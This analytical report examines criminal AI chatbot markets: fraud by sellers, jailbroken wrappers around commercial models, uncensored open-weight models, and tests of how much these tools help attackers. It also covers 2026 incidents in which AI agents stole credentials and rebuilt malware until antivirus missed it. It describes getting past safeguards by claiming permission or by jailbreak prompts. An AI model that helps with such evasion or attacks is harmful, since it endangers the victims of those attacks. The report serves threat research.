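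APEX AI was advertised on DarkForums as software that buyers could run themselves. Trellix treats this as the product's most important technical feature, but it relied on the advertisement for its description and could not verify that the tool consistently works as advertised. Even if buyers can host the software themselves, it may still send every question to another company's model, as KawaiiGPT apparently does.

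A seller called ApexDev, who may be connected with the first seller, offers APEX-AI through a website for $100 a month. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) records ApexDev advertising it on the Russian-language forum XSS on 12 April. Trellix thinks the website is probably the successor to the self-hosted version. If so, customers no longer run the software themselves and have to trust the seller about what the service runs on.

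ApexDev's advertisement describes APEX-AI as "regular artificial intelligence" with "no magic". The seller also released a program that exploits a flaw in the file-compression software WinRAR, and said APEX-AI had written it. Other hackers were already exploiting the flaw, which researchers discovered in July 2025, and the seller withheld the source code. The program therefore doesn't show which model wrote it or whether anyone had trained that model for the task.

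The boldest training claim comes from MessiahGPT's operator, who says the model was trained on dark web archives, leaked documents and unrestricted manuals, without any human feedback to teach it to refuse. The lack of feedback would explain why the model doesn't refuse, but only the training data could give it extra knowledge. Trellix couldn't verify the operator's account of either the data or the feedback.

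Cato Networks (2025) describes Nytheon AI, a Tor site that offers separate models for writing code, summarising and translating documents, and recognising text in images. Cato says the platform combines several technologies and jailbreaks. An operator can make a service look custom-made by giving specialised names to several existing models, without training any of them.

### Using a model without a seller

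In early 2026, Check Point Research found forum users with malware and hacking experience installing uncensored versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes. The users gave the models long lists of requests, including ones for ransomware, keyloggers and phishing kits. Both models date from 2023, and better open-weight models were available by 2026.

Users mostly gave each other basic advice, such as writing prompts in English or changing how much they compressed the model to fit on their computer. They discussed fine-tuning, but Check Point found that they were still only hoping to do it. A few people with local models offered to generate forbidden answers for others. This could develop into a service, though Check Point notes that earlier criminal chatbots largely failed to work as advertised.

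Check Point cites a comparison by the developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. Commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per vulnerability. The developers marked models run on local machines as "often broken". The local models were clearly less useful, because code has to compile before it can exploit anything, even though compiling doesn't guarantee that it will work.

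The gap is smaller for the best open-weight models. In their December study, Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimate that these models take five to 13 months to match closed models on hacking tasks. Both findings can be right, because the strongest open-weight models usually need far more memory than a home computer has. A user who can't afford that much memory has to choose a smaller model or rent a machine.

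Cisco Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused a task and switch to an uncensored version, which completed it. But in most of the activity Talos studied, people got a model to comply by telling it that they had permission. Attackers who can get help that easily have little reason to install an uncensored model.

### What do Hugging Face downloads measure?

In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labelled "abliterated", "uncensored", "unfiltered" or similar. People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, SiliconANGLE reports, or about 3,300 times per model on average.

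The count shows that models without refusals are easy to get, but it doesn't measure how many people use them for crime. One person may try many models, and an automated system may fetch the same model repeatedly. Many users also have legal reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Lin and colleagues classified 11,598 uncensored models by their descriptions, of which 3,446 mentioned sexual or other adult role-play and 413, less than 4 percent, mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Security professionals who test systems with the owner's permission may also use those 413 models.

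ThreatDown's download figure would imply about 2,200 crimes a month if one download in 10,000 led to a crime, but 22 if one in a million did. The download data don't support either rate over the other.

Download counts can also understate use, because a seller can serve thousands of customers from one download and people can share copies outside Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other leading platforms.

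Lin and colleagues' total is higher than ThreatDown's, although they collected their data a year earlier, because they also inferred whether a model was "uncensored" from its training data and the models it came from. ThreatDown counted only the labels that publishers chose. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count was the plain release of Mistral-7B, with almost 20 million downloads. Developers use that model for many kinds of ordinary software, so its popularity is almost no evidence of demand for criminal AI.

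### What would prove that fine-tuning adds criminal skill?

Criminals want more capable models. BI.ZONE found forum posts from developers looking for specialists to fine-tune models on malware source code and detailed descriptions of exploits. When BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but key parts were broken or incomplete. BI.ZONE estimates that most of the uncensored models on offer are already fine-tuned. If that training had added much skill, developers would have less reason to look for specialists to do it again.

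Forum users don't expect criminals to build a capable model soon. In a discussion described by ReliaQuest, users said nobody had made a real "AI hacker" because models give false answers and struggle with long tasks, and because money is lacking. Fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch. Of the 562 uncensored models on Hugging Face whose descriptions specify the training method, 523 were made by changing only a small part of the parameters, according to Lin and colleagues. The low cost makes experiments affordable, but it isn't evidence that fine-tuning adds criminal skill.

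To show that a seller had trained a model for crime, researchers would first need evidence of the training. They might obtain the model's parameters and compare them with the original model's, or find the training files in a leak. They would then need to test the model on tasks outside its training data and run the resulting code in a closed environment.

To test whether fine-tuning adds criminal skill, the seller's model should be compared with the same original model after someone has removed its refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers set each model 100 programming tasks. The original model refuses 80 and writes ten working programs. An abliterated copy refuses none and writes 50. The seller's fine-tuned version writes 53. The seller could advertise an improvement from ten to 53, but removing refusals would account for 40 of the 43 additional programs, and chance could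 easily explain the other three.

None of the known criminal chatbots has passed such a test. The dataset claimed for the original WormGPT is unverified, and the leaked WormGPT used news summaries. Sancho and colleagues inferred that Xanthorox was fine-tuned, but the fine-tuning seemed to add a persona and no criminal knowledge. Some AI developers have fine-tuned their own models for harmful tasks to measure what is possible, but those experiments don't show what sellers have achieved.

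The closest public candidates are models that companies have openly trained for offensive security. WhiteRabbitNeo publishes such models on Hugging Face and runs a website based on them, and Lin and colleagues found people recommending them on criminal forums. Because the parameters are public, researchers could compare them with abliterated copies of the original models. Lin and colleagues measured whether uncensored models would answer harmful requests and how harmful the answers looked, but not whether specialised training made the models better at hacking.

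## How many offers are frauds on other criminals?

Nobody knows what share of criminal chatbots are frauds, because no researcher has bought a representative sample of them. The known cases involve four kinds of deception, and one seller can use several at once. Some sellers take payment and deliver nothing. Others sell a free or ordinary model as a custom one, or imitate a famous brand. At least one group has asked for investment in a model that may never exist. Some of these deceptions hurt the buyer less than others, since a fake WormGPT that answers every question is still more useful than a login that doesn't work.

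### FraudGPT and its seller

FraudGPT is the clearest case of a seller having nothing to deliver. On 22 July 2023, a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel began advertising an unnamed AI service for $90 a month, claiming more than 3,000 successful users. Within a week, the channel was offering monthly subscriptions to FraudGPT for $90, DarkBARD for $100 and DarkBERT for $110, and lifetime access to DarkGPT for $200. The offers disappeared from the channel in August.

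Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, doubted that these were four new models. WormGPT's developers had needed months to build one, and the only evidence for FraudGPT was the seller's promotional material and demonstration videos. They guessed that all four products passed questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Their argument casts more doubt on the existence of four custom models than on whether the four products worked, since a seller can offer one jailbroken account under four names.

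Trend Micro was more suspicious in its later reports. *Back to the Hype* (2024) lists FraudGPT as a possible scam because its advertisement gave details as specific as the size of the training dataset but no proof that the product worked. It adds that a botched project could look the same. A few weeks later, in *Surging Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini named CanadianKingpin12 as DarkBERT's seller. They said the bundle had looked like a scam because its products were so similar and their advertisement had vanished after a week.

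Cisco Talos tried to get access to FraudGPT. Its dark web site advertised millions of sample phishing emails, more than 6,220 references to malware source code and a tool for checking stolen cards. After long negotiations on Telegram, the seller, CanadianKingpin12, gave the researchers a username and password that didn't work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack", a program for getting past FraudGPT's own login page, though someone who ran the site could have fixed the account. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and several other victims confirmed that the seller had cheated them.

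The failed purchase is strong evidence about one seller, but Talos doesn't date it, so it doesn't rule out a working FraudGPT at some other time. In June 2026, Rapid7 described FraudGPT as a "staple of the underground economy" that buyers use to run whole fraud schemes. Rapid7 shows the product's website but reports no purchase or test. Both accounts could be true if a different seller now uses the name. Until someone buys and tests the 2026 product, the failed purchase is better evidence than the website.

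### Ordinary models sold as new ones

BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as an entirely new criminal model and made videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. Trend Micro's researchers connected to a web address shown in one video and found only an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API. The videos may have been genuine, since a jailbroken OpenAI model can write scam scripts, but the claim that the answers came from a new model was false.

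Some competitors sold the same thing honestly. The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT advertised them as working jailbreaks of OpenAI's models with added privacy. A forum user who claimed to have tested Evil-GPT, which cost ten dollars, said it needed an OpenAI key to run. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought even this could be a bargain if the price included a key that the police couldn't trace to the buyer and a jailbreak that the seller kept up to date.

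Passing off an ordinary model as a custom one is probably the most common deception. Xanthorox was sold as a custom model but ran on Gemini, and the leaked WormGPT was Mistral-7B, a free model, sold as a hacking tool. By mid-2024, Sancho and Ciancaglini had still seen no real criminal language model on the market. They judged that most advertisements were for jailbreak services or outright scams, but didn't say how many were scams.

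### Fake WormGPT sites and an appeal to investors

In September 2023 Kaspersky found websites that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT. Their designs and prices differed, and some accepted credit cards or bank transfers as well as the cryptocurrency that WormGPT's developer had asked for. A buyer who enters card details on such a site may lose more than the subscription fee. WormGPT's developers had warned customers about imitations and published tips for recognising them.

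Kaspersky acknowledges that its evidence is indirect, and it doesn't report paying any of the sites. But the original WormGPT had closed seven weeks before Kaspersky published its findings on 27 September. By then no site could honestly sell a new subscription to the original, though some might have delivered another model under the same name.

The WormGPT name still had value in 2024, when criminal shops were selling an "original" WormGPT, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3 without explaining how they differed. Other sellers borrowed names from legitimate products. A security company had already used the name DarkBERT for a model that it trained on dark web text and used internally to classify pages and detect data leaks. DarkGemini's name comes from Google's chatbot. Names that weren't borrowed could also mislead. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that DevilGPT mostly collected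 various AI tools and did not provide an unrestricted model.

The operators of one site using the WormGPT name sought investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. That would be an average of more than $20,000 each, and the total would be over 100 times the WormGPT sales revenue that the Malla researchers traced in 2023. Ciancaglini and Sancho were still examining the claim when they wrote about it, and they describe no model, payment records or identified investors.

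The operators could be lying about the money, the model or both. A large total helps to attract investors whether or not it is true, because it makes the project look as if 147 other people have already looked into it and trusted it. But an appeal for money isn't proof of fraud. Some of the people who announce criminal models may intend to build them and then fail, though an investor would still lose the money.

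### What do forum users think?

Sophos has studied opinion on criminal forums three times. Its first study, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* (November 2023), covered Exploit, XSS, BreachForums and Hack Forums during the market's first months. AI was a minor topic. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period.

Many users distrusted the new chatbots. Some on Hack Forums and XSS called WormGPT a scam, and others said the same of FraudGPT. When XXXGPT appeared at $90 a month, one user asked whether it was just a jailbreak prompt, and another found that the demo still refused requests. A Hack Forums user warned others against paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks". Buyers didn't expect much of Evil-GPT, which cost $10, and it had a warmer reception, including a favourable review from a Hack Forums moderator. One user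 said it wasn't accurate enough for hacking questions or complex malware but could be worth having to play with.

These complaints show distrust but are poor evidence of how many products failed. WormGPT worked for a time, and one complaint came from a user whose licence had stopped working. Customers who lost the rest of a yearly subscription had reason to call the seller a scammer even though they had received a working chatbot.

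A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found only three new products of this kind. Forum staff reported that the link to Ev1L-AI, advertised as a free alternative to WormGPT, didn't work. A user dismissed HackerGPT as no different from normal ChatGPT. The third, NanoGPT, was apparently unfinished. The scam complaints involving AI that Sophos describes concerned other goods, such as a stolen dataset and a tool for checking Brazilian identity numbers. Buyers in these disputes accused sellers of using ChatGPT to write their code or their excuses.

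Sophos' 2026 follow-up, *AI in the underground*, found more interest in AI and continued doubts. The doubts were mostly about the technology, such as whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was as good at hacking as the company said, and less about particular chatbot sellers. Sophos didn't verify the tools' advertised abilities and thinks sellers are using talk of AI as marketing. One seller advertised an update that connected Cobalt Strike, a long-established attack tool, to Claude. Sophos thinks this sort of branding mainly sells convenience and automation, not new methods of attack.

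The same study shows how easily a seller can win trust. Two newcomers, CyberThreat and VOLTIC, offered access to commercial models and soon had endorsements from other accounts. The endorsements might have come from satisfied customers, friends or the sellers themselves. ApexDev, the seller of APEX-AI, had a longer record of good reviews but had also received several formal complaints. The complaints all seem to have ended in a settlement, and ApexDev continued to trade.

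### Why do these markets attract fraud?

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden differences in quality can destroy a market. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons", or bad cars. The owner knows how good a car is but the buyer doesn't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, which is too little for the owners of good cars.

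To illustrate his model with invented prices, suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the better cars leave the market, and the average remaining car is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though each car has a price that would suit both sides if they both knew its quality.

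Akerlof concluded that dishonest sellers do more harm than the amount they steal, because they also drive out honest trade. That result depends on his assumptions, and trade would continue if buyers valued the cars at more than twice what their owners did. Unlike a good car, a good criminal chatbot may cost little more to supply than a bad one if the seller rents the model. Sellers of working products can therefore survive at low prices, though a seller who delivers nothing has even lower costs.

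In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied this theory to chat rooms where criminals traded stolen card numbers and phishing kits. Participants called the cheats "rippers". A seller could sell the same card number many times, or sell a phishing kit with hidden code that sent him whatever the buyer stole. Buyers could not reverse payments or get refunds, and a ripper with a bad reputation could start again under a new name.

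Herley and Florêncio compare the risk of meeting a ripper to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a working card number brings the buyer $35, the price is $3.50, and buyers want to double their money on average. They must therefore get an average of $7 for each number they buy. If *q* is the share of offers that come from rippers:

35 × (1 − *q*) = 7, so *q* = 0.8

On these assumptions, 80 percent of the offers are fraudulent and people still buy. The number isn't a measurement, and it would be wrong to apply it to chatbots. Herley and Florêncio say that nobody could estimate the real rate, because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

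Their theory also predicts two levels of market. Criminals who find a reliable partner keep dealing with that partner and avoid the tax. This leaves open markets to newcomers, people with no better connections, and the rippers who prey on them. If this holds for AI services, the chatbots researchers find on public websites and Telegram will include more frauds than those circulating among trusted contacts.

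Herley and Florêncio argue that security companies and others who repeat exaggerated claims about criminal profits attract inexperienced people to these markets, which benefits only the rippers, who cheat other criminals. WormGPT fits this argument well, since imitators appeared soon after the news coverage of July 2023.

### How much do escrow, reputation and free trials help?

Large forums have better protection than the chat rooms of 2009. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* describes guarantors, who hold the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived and match the description. Most guarantors charge a commission. Using one is usually optional, but some forums can ban a seller who refuses. Scammers respond by impersonating guarantors.

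A cheated buyer can also open an arbitration case, in which moderators hear both sides. Accused sellers rarely pay the money back, according to Dark Reading's *Metaparasites & the Dark Web*. More often they dispute the complaint, and forums temporarily or permanently ban those who don't respond. Sellers with new accounts lose almost nothing from a ban because, unlike established sellers, they haven't built a valuable reputation.

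These systems suit a single delivery better than a subscription. A guarantor can check that a login works and release the money, but the service can still close a month later. Buyers who deal with a seller directly on Telegram or an ordinary website may have no guarantor or arbitration.

Free trials help more with chatbots than with stolen cards, because a buyer can see at once whether the bot refuses a request. The XXXGPT demonstration saved at least one person from paying $90 for a censored chatbot. But a trial doesn't show which model the bot runs on, whether the seller keeps records, or whether the service will last. The fake WormGPT sites exploited buyers' trust in trials by charging for them in advance.

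### When is an unreliable tool worth buying?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal chatbot costs $50 and is worth $200 to a buyer if it works. Buying it is worthwhile on average if the chance that it works is more than 25 percent. A buyer could rationally pay even if 60 percent of the products were fakes, because a 40 percent chance of getting $200 is worth $80.

This changes if the buyer has a free alternative, such as an uncensored model on a home computer. If the alternative is worth $180, a working chatbot adds only $20, so it isn't worth $50 even if it is certain to work. The table shows how the required chance depends on the alternative's value.

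| Value of the free alternative to the buyer | What a working chatbot adds | Chance of working needed at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | More than 25% |
| $100 | $100 | More than 50% |
| $150 | $50 | Breaks even only if certain to work |
| $180 | $20 | Not worth buying |

People who can use the alternative leave the market, so most of the remaining customers can't use it or don't know about it. They are probably also worse at judging whether a product is real, which makes fraud easier. A low price brings back some of the people who left. At ten dollars, the buyer with the $180 alternative would need only a better than 50 percent chance that the product is real, which may be one reason forum users were more forgiving of Evil-GPT.

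Even a genuine criminal chatbot may be a poor purchase if a ready-made script already does the job. Hughes and colleagues found that people with little skill got less use from AI coding tools than from these scripts, which circulate widely on criminal forums.

### Why is there no overall fraud rate?

The best numbers on forum fraud come from complaints. Sophos' *Cybercriminals scam each other out of millions of dollars* (2022) reports that users of Exploit, XSS and BreachForums lost more than $2.5 million to each other in 12 months. According to FutureCIO, this came from about 600 scams, with claims ranging from $2 to $160,000. The average loss was therefore about $4,200, far more than a chatbot subscription. The study covered all kinds of goods and came out before WormGPT existed. It also doesn't give the number of honest sales, so it can't be used to calculate a fraud rate even for those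 forums.

Complaints could understate the number of frauds because some victims stay silent, or overstate it because customers also complain about products that worked. Similarly, the five paid services that the Malla researchers couldn't obtain weren't necessarily frauds, since one of them was WormGPT.

Researchers could estimate the fraud rate with test purchases. They would first list every criminal chatbot advertised in a chosen set of forums, Telegram channels and websites during a fixed period, merging advertisements for the same service. They would then choose services from the list at random and buy each one without telling the seller who they were. A service that never arrived, or that refused the requests it claimed to answer, would count as a fraud. The researchers would check again after one and three months whether each service had closed.

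If 40 of 100 randomly chosen purchases failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 30 and 50 percent. If eight of 20 failed, the range would be roughly 20 to 60 percent, too wide to show whether most offers are genuine. At $100 each, 100 purchases would cost $10,000, and much of that money would go to criminals, which is a legal and ethical obstacle. Some sellers might also refuse buyers they suspected of being researchers, and a study should report these refusals instead of counting them as frauds.

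The result would still be the share of offers that are frauds, not the share of buyers who are cheated. If nine fake services had ten buyers each and one working service had 1,000 buyers, 90 percent of the offers would be frauds but only about 8 percent of the buyers would have been cheated. To estimate the share of buyers cheated, researchers would also need sales records, which might come from leaked databases or cryptocurrency payments.

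## What can a buyer do with these tools, and do capable attackers use them?

A criminal chatbot that works as advertised may still not make its buyer more dangerous. That depends on its uplift, which is how much more the buyer can do with it than with the best alternative already available. For most buyers, the alternatives include mainstream chatbots, free uncensored models, phishing kits and ready-made scripts from forums.

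A convincing phishing email doesn't show uplift by itself. If ChatGPT would write much the same text when asked for a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, a fraudster gains little by paying for a criminal chatbot. Code that compiles, meaning that a computer can turn it into a program that runs, doesn't show uplift either, because even a program that only prints "hello" compiles. Working ransomware gives no uplift to somebody who could have downloaded a better version. To measure uplift, researchers have to try the same task with the chatbot and with whatever the buyer would otherwise use, but most tests of criminal chatbots include only the chatbot.

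### What the 2023 services could write

The Malla study contains the most detailed tests. Lin and colleagues sent 31 requests, three times each, to every one of the nine paid services they had obtained. Twenty-one requests asked for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The requests came from the sellers' own advertisements, which should have favoured the services, since sellers would normally advertise with examples that work.

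The researchers checked whether the code compiled, whether the websites worked in a browser, and whether a standard readability formula rated the emails easy to read. They then ran the code through VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, and the emails through a spam filter called OOPSpam. The table gives the percentage of all answers that passed.

| Service | Code compiles | Code compiles and passes antivirus scan | Email is readable | Email is readable and passes spam filter | Website works |
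|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | 67 | 67 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| DarkGPT | 65 | 63 | 87 | 13 | 33 |
| Evil-GPT | 57 | 52 | 93 | 27 | 20 |
| WolfGPT | 52 | 52 | 100 | 67 | 13 |
| CodeGPT | 29 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| BadGPT | 22 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| FreedomGPT | 21 | 21 | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| MakerGPT | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| XXXGPT | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, but they produced code that compiled in 67, 22 and 5 percent of their answers, respectively. Much of the difference comes from how often they produced any code, which EscapeGPT did in 78 percent of its answers and XXXGPT in 14 percent. A buyer's results therefore depended heavily on the seller's jailbreak and not only on the model.

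The antivirus results are less alarming than they look. Antivirus programs recognise much malware by its resemblance to known samples, so they may miss newly written code. Harmless code would also pass, so two security professionals reviewed 30 programs that had passed the scan. They found that only four were harmless. The rest had functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. But a scan of a file doesn't show whether security software would stop the program once it was running on a victim's computer.

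WolfGPT's emails got past the spam filter far more often than those from the other services, apparently because they were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the others, and so contained fewer of the words that the filter counts against an email. A fraudster could get the same advantage by asking any chatbot to write short emails.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the services could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular software flaw. They asked for exploits for two known flaws in VICIdial, a free program for call centres, and installed a vulnerable copy to attack. The services wrote 50 exploits. Only 22 compiled, and none of those worked. Five contained the right general kind of attack, but eight only printed a description of the flaw and eight downloaded a web page about it.

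The researchers then tried these 22, and 17 more written for a third flaw, on WebGoat, a training program with deliberate weaknesses. Seven of the 39 succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. These services had two of the lower compile rates in the table, so the compile rate was a poor guide to which services could write a working exploit. Beginners' courses explain the kind of weaknesses WebGoat has, so these successes are weak evidence of uplift.

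The study's test of phishing on people comes closer to measuring uplift, because it compared the chatbots' phishing with phishing made without them. Eighty-three participants in the United States each looked at nine emails and nine websites, a mix of genuine ones, phishing from before the release of GPT-3.5, and phishing made by criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent.

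In this test the chatbots produced worse phishing than criminals already had. With about 250 answers in each group, the gap for emails is barely larger than chance could explain, but the gap for websites is more convincing. The chatbots' emails were also less varied. About 77 percent urgently pressed the reader for account details, money or something similar, compared with 30 percent of the older emails. The older emails more often invited a reply or had an attachment. The test left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot phishing. Participants were also generally suspicious, labelling nearly 40 percent of the genuine emails as phishing.

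A less persuasive email can still be profitable if a chatbot writes it in seconds and the fraudster sends thousands. The study did not measure the time saved. A mainstream chatbot would save just as much time if it agreed to help.

These results cover only services that worked. Lin and colleagues also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, whose websites advertised automatic access by email, but received nothing. The average buyer in 2023 therefore probably got worse results than those in the table. A wrapper around a 2026 model should write much better code than any of the nine services, since most of them ran on models that are now obsolete.

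### Tests of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Unit 42 tested two newer services on a few typical tasks in late 2025. WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note and a script for encrypting PDF files on a Windows computer, with an optional part for sending stolen data to the attacker. KawaiiGPT also wrote a ransom note, as well as an email that imitated a bank, a script for moving from one Linux computer to another, and a script for finding saved emails and sending them out.

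Neither service refused these requests. Unit 42 calls the code functional, but it also calls scripts from both services "rudimentary" and says the one for moving between computers contains nothing very new. That script logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker would already need a working login. Unit 42 reports no test against a protected computer and no comparison with another model.

A ransom note and a short encryption script are among the easiest parts of a ransomware operation to get without KawaiiGPT. Breaking in is a large part of the work, and attackers also have to avoid detection, find the files that matter, deal with backups and collect the money without revealing who they are. Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that KawaiiGPT lets novices deploy a complete ransomware operation, leaving the user to "focus solely on breaching the target system". Sancho and colleagues' tests of Xanthorox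 also lacked a comparison with another model.

### How do criminal chatbots compare with other models?

The security company Forescout ran the closest thing to an uplift test. Between February and April 2025, its researchers gave the same four tasks to 17 commercial models, 16 open-weight models and 11 "underground" models. The underground group included Telegram bots with names like WormGPT and hacking-themed bots on FlowGPT. In two tasks, the model had to find a flaw in a short piece of code. In the other two, one harder than the other, it had to write a working exploit for a small practice program.

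None of the open-weight models fully solved any task. Nine of the 11 underground models found the first flaw, seven found the second, and six produced the easier exploit, but none managed the harder one. The commercial models did best overall, and three of them produced a working exploit for the harder program.

On these tasks, an underground chatbot was more useful than a small model on a home computer but no more useful than the best commercial models. The strongest underground service, WeaponisedGPT, was built on a version of GPT-4. Forescout concluded that attackers might do better to use commercial models directly. To get help from those models, the researchers presented themselves as security professionals, and safeguards still limited some of the models.

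The comparison is a little unfair to the criminal products because Forescout did not pay for their premium versions. Three sellers agreed to run the hardest task themselves and send back at least part of the answer, but none of their answers solved it. Seven other Telegram bots seemed abandoned, although some had offered "lifetime access" for as much as $300.

Forescout also found that a wrapper can make a model less useful. Telegram limits messages to 4,096 characters, too few for the long error reports that exploit writing involves. Some bots treated each message as a new conversation, so they could not correct their earlier attempts. FlowGPT's website treated special characters in the code as formatting and removed them. One bot, a version of DarkGPT, refused to write an exploit. A person who used the same models directly would have avoided most of these problems.

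When Forescout repeated the experiment in 2026, its researchers found no underground model that seemed worth testing. They instead tested eight commercial and open-weight models, using simple prompts meant to imitate an inexperienced attacker. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the easier exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, wrote both exploits. Part of the improvement came from using the models as agents that could run commands, read the results and try again by themselves. In 2025 a researcher had guided each model through the exploit tasks by hand.

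The alternative to a criminal chatbot therefore improved a great deal in a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit tasks, which shows why some buyers still want a service advertised as never refusing.

### Where inexperienced users get stuck

BI.ZONE found that popular uncensored models left key parts of their scripts broken, and it concludes that an attack chain tends to break when the operator lacks skill. An example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose a ransomware attack has four steps and fails if any of them fails. A novice has a 10 percent chance of breaking in, 50 percent of getting a working encryption program, 10 percent of spreading through the network unnoticed and 50 percent of collecting payment, so the whole attack has about a 0.25 percent chance of success. A skilled attacker's chances at the same steps are 80, 95, 80 and 90 percent, or about 55 percent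 overall.

A chatbot that always supplies a working encryption program changes only the second step:

| Attacker | Chance of success without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Skilled attacker | 54.7% | 57.6% | 2.9 |

The chatbot doubles the novice's chance, to one in 200. The skilled attacker gains more than ten times as many percentage points, despite nearly always being able to get a working program without it. The result would change if AI helped with every step, as agents increasingly do.

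Forescout's 2025 tests support BI.ZONE's conclusion. Even the models that succeeded needed a researcher to interpret error messages and steer them away from methods that could not work on the target program. The models' wrong answers also sounded confident, which is most likely to mislead the beginners who depend on them.

The 2026 models needed less help on the practice tasks but still made mistakes on real software. Forescout asked the same eight models to find serious flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. Claude Opus 4.6 found a real one in three of five attempts. Kimi K2.5, which had solved all four practice tasks, reported only false alarms in its five attempts. An expert could test such reports and discard the false ones, but a novice might spend days trying to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

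Observations of criminals support this. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even after AI coding tools became common in the underground in 2026, only people who were already skilled used them effectively. Sophos describes a "knowledge gap" on forums, where users ask each other for help with basic tasks such as setting up access to a model.

### What serious attackers use

Incident reports from 2026 show capable attackers using mainstream models directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude.

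Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

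The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key gave the attacker direct access to Claude and the sort of anonymity that sellers of criminal chatbots advertise.

A Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude at every stage of its operations. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with state-linked spying, and its attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The human operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

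One French-speaking hacktivist (a person who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist also built a custom tool to find and test exposed keys and directed the development of an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw. Claude may have done much of the programming, but someone who can plan and manage such a project isn't a typical buyer of a $50 chatbot. The case is better evidence that one capable person can now do the work of a team than it is for Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers.

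Anthropic also uses the word "uplift", but to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than they would without it. This estimates how much AI in general helps attackers, so it can't show whether a criminal chatbot helps more than Claude does.

Google's reports describe a similar change. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, in early 2025 attackers mostly used AI to save time on tasks such as fixing code and writing phishing messages, and state-backed groups largely failed to get around Gemini's safeguards. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had probably used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The code was written like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Google did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini. The exploit bypassed the second login check on a popular administration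 program, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do.

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a faster kind of attack that used AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of logins in under six hours. The attacker built the agent system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions for agents, and playbooks written in advance. The agents fixed problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying it was now safe to assume that all attackers use AI "in some capacity".

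In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent, which favoured speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system exploited flaws for which fixes already existed, according to Markovic (2026) in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, so it mainly endangered organisations that had not installed their updates. Anthropic had described a largely autonomous campaign a year earlier, so whether this attack was the first depends on how "fully automated" is defined.

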